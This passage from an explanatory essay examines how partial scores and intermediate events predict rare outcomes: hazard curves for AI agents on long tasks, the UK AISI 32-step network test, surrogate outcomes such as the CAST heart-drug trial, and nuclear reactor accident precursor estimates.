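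METR's own estimates suggest that the hazard isn't quite constant. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes. A constant hazard would put the 80% point at 19 minutes. One way to allow for the difference is to add an exponent:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

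The hazard is constant if $\kappa=1$ and falls during a task if $\kappa<1$. METR's two figures give $\kappa\approx0.83$, but this is only a rough check because the figures come from a fitted curve with a different shape.

For a 16-hour task, the constant hazard predicts that this model succeeds about one time in 79,000, while the version with $\kappa=0.83$ predicts about one time in 1,100. The two predictions are equal at 59 minutes and differ by less than a factor of two at four hours. If an evaluator fits a curve to short tasks and extends it to very long ones, the estimate depends mostly on which curve they chose.

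The step-by-step experiments described earlier don't show which choice is right, because the hazard rose during a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* but the error rate per move stayed stable in the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

The hazard can fall in pooled data even if no single attempt becomes safer as it goes on. Weak attempts may fail first, such as those described in the section on bias that misread the instructions, and so may attempts at hard tasks. To separate these explanations, evaluators need records of where each attempt failed, preferably from many attempts at the same task.

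### Average steps on a 32-step network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results in 2026 from a 32-step test on a simulated computer network. One model completed 16 steps on average but never all 32. A later model completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and in a subsequent test 6 of 10 attempts succeeded.

An average of 16 steps is a partial score of 50%, which is consistent with any completion rate from 0% to 50%. If every attempt passes the first 16 steps and then gets stuck on the same obstacle, the completion rate is zero and stays there until a model can get past that obstacle. The rate may then jump if the remaining steps are easy.

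Now suppose instead that the model has the same chance $q$ of passing each step and that an attempt ends at its first failure. The average number of steps is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{32}q^i=\frac{q\,(1-q^{32})}{1-q}$$

This equals 16 when $q$ is about 95.3%, which gives a completion rate $q^{32}$ of about 22%. At that rate, ten attempts would all fail about 9% of the time. An evaluator who assumed a constant hazard would therefore have expected completions soon, perhaps from the same model with more attempts.

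So the average served as a warning only when combined with an assumption about the later steps. The point where each attempt stopped would have been more informative. If attempts stop at many different points in the network, some close to the last step, this suggests that the model is close to completing the task. When they all stop at the same step, the pattern suggests that the model lacks one skill it needs to continue, which the evaluator could test separately from a prepared state.

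The later improvement is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the completion rate is 7% to 65% after 3 completions in 10 attempts, and 26% to 88% after 6 in 10. If both tests had the same true rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. The completions do prove that agents can finish the network, which an average number of steps could not have proved.

Counting steps works here because the designers built a route into the network and know its steps. An evaluator has no such list for a network without a planted route. Counting the machines an agent has reached would still give a partial score, but two successful attempts might go through different machines, in which case none of those machines would be a milestone that every success has to pass. An agent could also reach many machines without getting any closer to the goal.

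## Medicine and reactor safety: intermediate events checked against rare outcomes

Agent evaluations have few completed attempts to check their partial scores against. Medicine and reactor safety have relied on intermediate events for longer, and researchers in both fields later compared those events with the outcome. A trial of two heart drugs found that they suppressed a warning sign but more than doubled the death rate. In reactor safety, an estimate based on partly completed accidents was at least 30 times higher than one based on the failure rates of pumps and valves.

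### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is available sooner or changes in more patients. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes. Surrogates differ from milestones because the outcome can occur without them. If $S$ is the surrogate event and $Y$ is death, then

$$P(Y)=P(S)\,P(Y\mid S)+P(\text{not }S)\,P(Y\mid \text{not }S)$$

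If $S$ had to occur before every death, the second term would be zero, and a treatment that eliminated $S$ would also eliminate the deaths. When $S$ is only a surrogate, a treatment can eliminate it and leave deaths unchanged, or even increase them.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. It must predict the outcome, and once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment $A$ the patient received must tell us nothing more about the outcome:

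$$P(Y\mid S, A)=P(Y\mid S)$$

This condition has the same form as the milestone Markov property, with the treatment in place of the earlier stages, and is much stronger than correlation. A side effect that kills patients without changing the surrogate violates it.

The criterion can fail even if the treatment has no side effects. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unmeasured factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose two patients have the same blood pressure, but only one takes a drug to lower it. Without the drug, that patient's blood pressure would be higher, and the patient may be sicker in ways that nobody measured. In extreme cases a treatment improves the surrogate on average but makes the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The paper's example is a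 change to an online service that greatly increases use among loyal customers but slightly reduces it among those about to cancel, so average use rises but more customers leave.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly, and an extra beat can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to test whether the drugs prevented sudden death.

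The trial's results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, cover 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, patients also had to have an ejection fraction (the share of blood the main chamber pumps out with each beat) of 55% or less. Before randomization, doctors tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. The trial therefore tested the drugs in patients whose extra beats, the surrogate, had already been reduced.

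Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the deaths in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, after an average follow-up of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

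The difference of 4.8 percentage points is about four standard errors and means one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives higher ratios than these counts, 3.6 for arrhythmic death and 2.5 for all deaths. Those ratios match the preliminary results of 1989, when the investigators stopped both drugs early. A follow-on trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early because of excess deaths.

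An analyst who assumed that suppressing the extra beats would halve the death rate would have forecast a rate of about 1.7% for the treated patients. The actual rate was nearly five times as high.

The most likely explanation is that the drugs made other rhythm disturbances more dangerous. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scarred heart muscle and a poor blood supply, which were common in these patients. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply were about equally frequent in both groups but were more often fatal in the treated group. If so, even a step that always comes before death could have misled the investigators, because counting how often patients reach it doesn't show whether the treatment changes their risk of dying afterwards.

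An earlier, much smaller trial had found more deaths among patients given a related drug, lorcainide. In 1980 Cowley and colleagues gave the drug to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that nine patients on the drug and one on placebo had died by week six. Among the patients still available for monitoring that week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. Cowley and colleagues concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmias.

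That comparison leaves out the patients who died. If we count a death as at least as bad as a severe arrhythmia, 11 of 33 patients on lorcainide and 14 of 35 on placebo had a bad result, which is no clear difference. Agent evaluations can have the same problem if they score a late step only in attempts that reach it.

CAST shows that a surrogate with a plausible mechanism and a known correlation with death can improve under a treatment that increases deaths. It doesn't discredit surrogates in general. The trial tested a few drugs on patients who had recently had heart attacks, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied its results too widely.

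### How surrogates add precision

Researchers still use surrogates because waiting for the final outcome can take years. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) combined several of them in *The Surrogate Index*. A surrogate index is a prediction of the long-term outcome from short-term measurements and background characteristics, as *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines it. The method has three steps:

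1. In historical data that include the final outcome, estimate the average outcome $\mu(S,X)$ for people with short-term measurements $S$ and background characteristics $X$.
2. Calculate $\mu(S,X)$ for everyone in a new experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction in the treated group with the average in the control group.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions. No unmeasured factor may affect both who receives the treatment and their outcomes. Randomization ensures this. Prentice's condition must hold given the background characteristics. The relation between the short-term measurements and the outcome must be the same in the historical data and the experiment.

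The gain in precision comes from splitting the variance of the outcome into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mu(S,X)\bigr)+\mathrm{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid S,X)\bigr]$$

The second part is the variation among people with the same measurements and characteristics. If Prentice's condition holds, this variation contains no information about the treatment, and the index removes it.

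Suppose one patient in 20 relapses, one in 20 of those dies, and nobody dies without a relapse. The variance of the death indicator is 0.0025, while that of the index is 0.00012. Comparing the index therefore gives as much precision as comparing deaths in about 21 times as many patients, if historical data have already established the death rate after a relapse. If the treatment changes that rate, the index does not reflect the change.

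Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They could have estimated the program's effect on average employment over nine years from employment in the first year and a half. The standard error was 35% lower than with the nine-year data, a reduction that would otherwise require about 2.4 times as many participants.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar check on discounts for *Boston Globe* subscribers. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing discounts to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the newspaper's existing policy. The early data helped only when combined with historical data to forecast long-term revenue.

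Kallus and Mao, in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020), do without Prentice's condition. Without it, a surrogate adds nothing if the experiment has recorded everyone's final outcome, much as milestones recorded during complete attempts cancel out. It helps when some outcomes are missing, because it gives partial information about those participants. In the simplest case, chance alone determines whose outcome is known. Let $r$ be the share of known outcomes and $R^2$ the share of the outcome's variance that the surrogate explains. Using the surrogate then multiplies the variance of the estimate by

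$$1-(1-r)R^2$$

If outcomes are known for a fifth of the participants and the surrogate explains half the variance in the outcome, the variance of the estimate falls by 40%. For a rare outcome the gain is usually small. In the relapse example, the surrogate explains only 4.8% of the variance in the outcome, even though every death follows a relapse. If the outcome is known for one patient in ten, the variance of the estimate falls by about 4%. Almost all of the 21-fold gain above therefore comes from assuming that the treatment doesn't change the death rate after a relapse.

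### Ordered outcome scales

Researchers can also gain precision by recording the final outcome in more detail. Stroke trials often use the modified Rankin scale, which has seven levels from no symptoms (0) to death (6). Many trials reduce it to a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the patient can live independently, and so discard the differences within each group. Every level of this scale matters directly to patients, unlike extra heartbeats.

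A formula by the statistician John Whitehead gives the approximate gain. It assumes that the treatment changes the odds of a better outcome by the same factor wherever we divide the scale. If $\bar p_j$ is the share of patients at level $j$, averaged over the two groups, the number of patients needed is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_j \bar p_j^{\,3}}$$

The sum is 1/49 when patients are spread evenly over seven levels and 1/4 when a yes-or-no outcome divides them in half, so the ordered analysis needs about 23% fewer patients than the yes-or-no analysis. It needs 62% fewer than an analysis that counts only deaths, which would be one patient in seven here.

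The gain in real trials is similar. In 2008 the Optimising Analysis of Stroke Trials Collaboration tested methods of analysis on 55 treatment comparisons covering 54,173 patients. Ordered analysis reduced the required number of patients by 28% on average compared with a yes-or-no outcome. But for drugs that dissolve blood clots, it required 22% more. These drugs help many patients recover but cause fatal bleeding in a few, so they don't shift outcomes in the same direction across the whole scale. In such cases, an average improvement on the scale is poor evidence about deaths.

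### Two estimates of reactor accidents

The steps towards a reactor accident are closer to true milestones. Severe core damage usually starts with a disturbance, such as the loss of the main water supply that removes heat from the reactor. Every system that could then cool the core adequately must also fail. Engineers draw these possibilities as an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage.

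The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated these probabilities from the failure rates of components such as pumps and valves. It put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, a review committee recommended that the Commission also analyze what had gone wrong at operating plants. The resulting program began in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which severely damaged a reactor core.

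*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed more than 500 in detail, and identified 169 as accident precursors, meaning events that formed part of a possible path to core damage. Some were disturbances that the safety systems had handled, and others were failures of a safety system at a time when it was not needed. For each precursor, the study estimated the probability that the remaining steps to core damage would also have occurred. It then added these probabilities and divided the total by 432 reactor-years of operation.

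| Event | Estimated probability of severe core damage |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 2, 1979 | 1.0 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 0.25 |
| 49 other significant precursors combined | about 0.3 |

The total of about 1.9 gives 0.0045 per reactor-year, the top of the published range, which starts at 0.0017. This range corresponds to one accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years or so, 34 to 90 times the rate in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

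The comparison isn't exact, because the *Reactor Safety Study* analyzed two plants, while the precursor estimate was an average over all US plants of the main type. The studies also defined the outcome differently, since a core can suffer severe damage without melting. Still, at a rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in 432 reactor-years would have been about 2%.

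### Failures with a common cause

The two studies' estimates for single events were sometimes close. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that a plant would lose its outside power supply 0.04 times a year, and the precursor records gave 0.041. The estimates differed much more for the auxiliary feedwater system, a set of backup pumps that helps cool the core when the main water supply fails. The precursor estimate of its probability of failing when needed was about 0.0011, 30 times the *Reactor Safety Study* estimate of 0.000037.

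A system with several pumps should rarely fail if the pumps fail independently. But *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) lists the failures behind the higher figure, and in several of them one cause had disabled more than one pump. Clogged strainers blocked the water supply at Point Beach and Kewaunee. At Turkey Point, three pumps failed to start in a test, largely because workers had overtightened the packing that seals them. In a different system at Maine Yankee, ice from a single storm stopped one valve from opening and another from opening fully.

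Even a small share of common causes can dominate the result. Suppose each of two pumps fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability is

$$0.1\times 0.01+(0.9\times0.01)^2\approx 0.0011$$

or about 11 times as high. A second backup pump then adds very little protection against a cause that disables all of them.

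The *Reactor Safety Study* allowed for common causes. Where it lacked data, it sometimes estimated the probability of joint failure as the geometric mean of two limits. The lower limit is the product of the failure probabilities, which applies if failures are independent, and the upper limit is the smaller of the two probabilities, which applies if they are completely dependent. For the two pumps this gives one in 1,000, close to the figure above. But the true probability may not be near the geometric mean, and the limits here differ by a factor of 100.

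Common causes probably explain only part of the 30-fold gap. The precursor estimate for auxiliary feedwater came from eight events, some of which operators could have corrected quickly. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, put the failure probability at 0.0002, still about six times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s value. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, Minogue (1983) nevertheless named common causes and subtle interactions between systems as important reasons why the two kinds of estimate differed.

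### Objections to the precursor estimate

INPO argued that the overall precursor estimate was 30 times too high, mainly because it gave operators too little credit for improvising. The Browns Ferry fire shows how much depended on this judgment. The fire burned through electrical cables and disabled the reactor's main high-pressure cooling systems. Operators opened valves to lower the pressure so that other pumps could supply water. The valves later closed, and it took more than three hours to regain control of them, but the water never fell below the top of the fuel. Both groups used similar event trees to estimate how close this had come to core damage:

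| | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of high-pressure cooling | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Failure to lower the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Loss of low-pressure cooling | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Severe core damage | 0.39 | less than 0.004 |

The groups' moderate disagreements about each step compounded into a hundredfold disagreement about the result. More event reports could not resolve this disagreement, because the groups differed on what would have happened after the reported events.

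INPO's estimate was probably too low for the 1970s. According to Minogue, it counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding precursors from the later years. It also factored in improvements that plants made after Three Mile Island.

The treatment of Three Mile Island caused a separate error. A. Ruslik, a member of the Commission's staff, told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS, 1983) that giving the accident a weight of 1 biased the estimate. Suppose a precursor has a true probability $v$ of ending in core damage. Counting it as $v$ whatever happens is unbiased, and so is counting it as 1 if the core is damaged and 0 otherwise. Counting it as 1 after an accident and as $v$ after a near miss gives an average of

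$$v\times 1+(1-v)\times v=2v-v^2$$

which is nearly twice the true value when $v$ is small.

An estimate can also count the same accident twice when a disturbance and a failed safety system each appear as precursors to it. Suppose disturbances happen $\lambda$ times a year and the safety system is out of order for a fraction $q$ of the time. Over $T$ years, the observed disturbances contribute $\lambda T\times q$ expected accidents. The safety system is out of order for $qT$ years, and those periods contribute $qT\times\lambda$. These are the same accidents, so adding them doubles the estimate. Basin and colleagues note that the published range includes an approximate correction for multiple counting.

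Other errors made the estimate too low. A check of a tenth of the event reports found four precursors that the first screening had missed, which suggested that the screening had found about 83% of all precursors. The program also failed to recognize the importance of an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that resembled the start of the Three Mile Island accident, because the plant's report left out important details.

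Event trees can also omit whole routes to an accident. Minogue wrote that risk studies could easily predict the system failures at Three Mile Island but modeled the operators' mistaken actions poorly. According to Minogue, the Rancho Seco event arguably belonged to a class of accident that earlier studies had not treated. An accident on an omitted route need not involve the system failures in the tree, so the omission makes the estimate too low, as a bypassed milestone does.

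### The later record

After reviewing the criticisms, the program lowered its estimate for 1969 to 1979 only slightly. A second report covered 1980 and 1981, when no US power reactor suffered severe core damage. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) gives the second report's final figure.

| Estimate | Severe core damage or core melt, per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
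| Precursors from 1969–79, first published range | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 |
| The same range divided by INPO's factor of 30 | 1 in 17,600 to 1 in 6,700 |
| Precursors from 1969–79, revised range | 1 in 770 to 1 in 290 |
| Average of published plant risk studies, early 1983 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| Precursors from 1980–81, final estimate | 1 in 6,250 |

Sattison gives a single accident rate of 0.0023 per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979, the same as the observed rate of one accident in 432 reactor-years. The precursors therefore added little to the estimate of the overall rate that could be made from Three Mile Island alone. Excluding the three largest events lowers the precursor estimate to about 0.0007, roughly twice the average of the plant risk studies. Minogue considered the two methods consistent once those events were excluded, on the assumption that plants had fixed the problems that caused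 them.

The precursors were more useful for deciding what to fix. Minogue considered identifying the most important event sequences the program's most reliable use, and the overall accident frequency its least reliable result, because the frequency depended most on extrapolation. Basin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, although they worked for the company that had done much of the original study. Plants removed the strainers that had clogged at Point Beach and Kewaunee, which was worthwhile whichever overall estimate was right.

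The estimate for 1980 and 1981 better shows what intermediate events can add to a record without accidents. US plants ran for roughly 140 reactor-years in that period, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one accident in 47 reactor-years. The estimate based on precursors was more than 100 times lower. Part of the drop from the 1970s estimate may reflect changes in method, and Sattison warns against reading trends from the program's reports because its models and selection rules kept changing.

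US power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another case of severe core damage. At the rate estimated for the 1970s, we would expect about nine. That estimate may still have been right for its own period, since plants changed a great deal after Three Mile Island. We would expect about 0.6 accidents at the rate estimated from the 1980–81 precursors and 0.2 at the *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate, so the record is compatible with both. It can rule out only rates above about one per 1,300 reactor-years.
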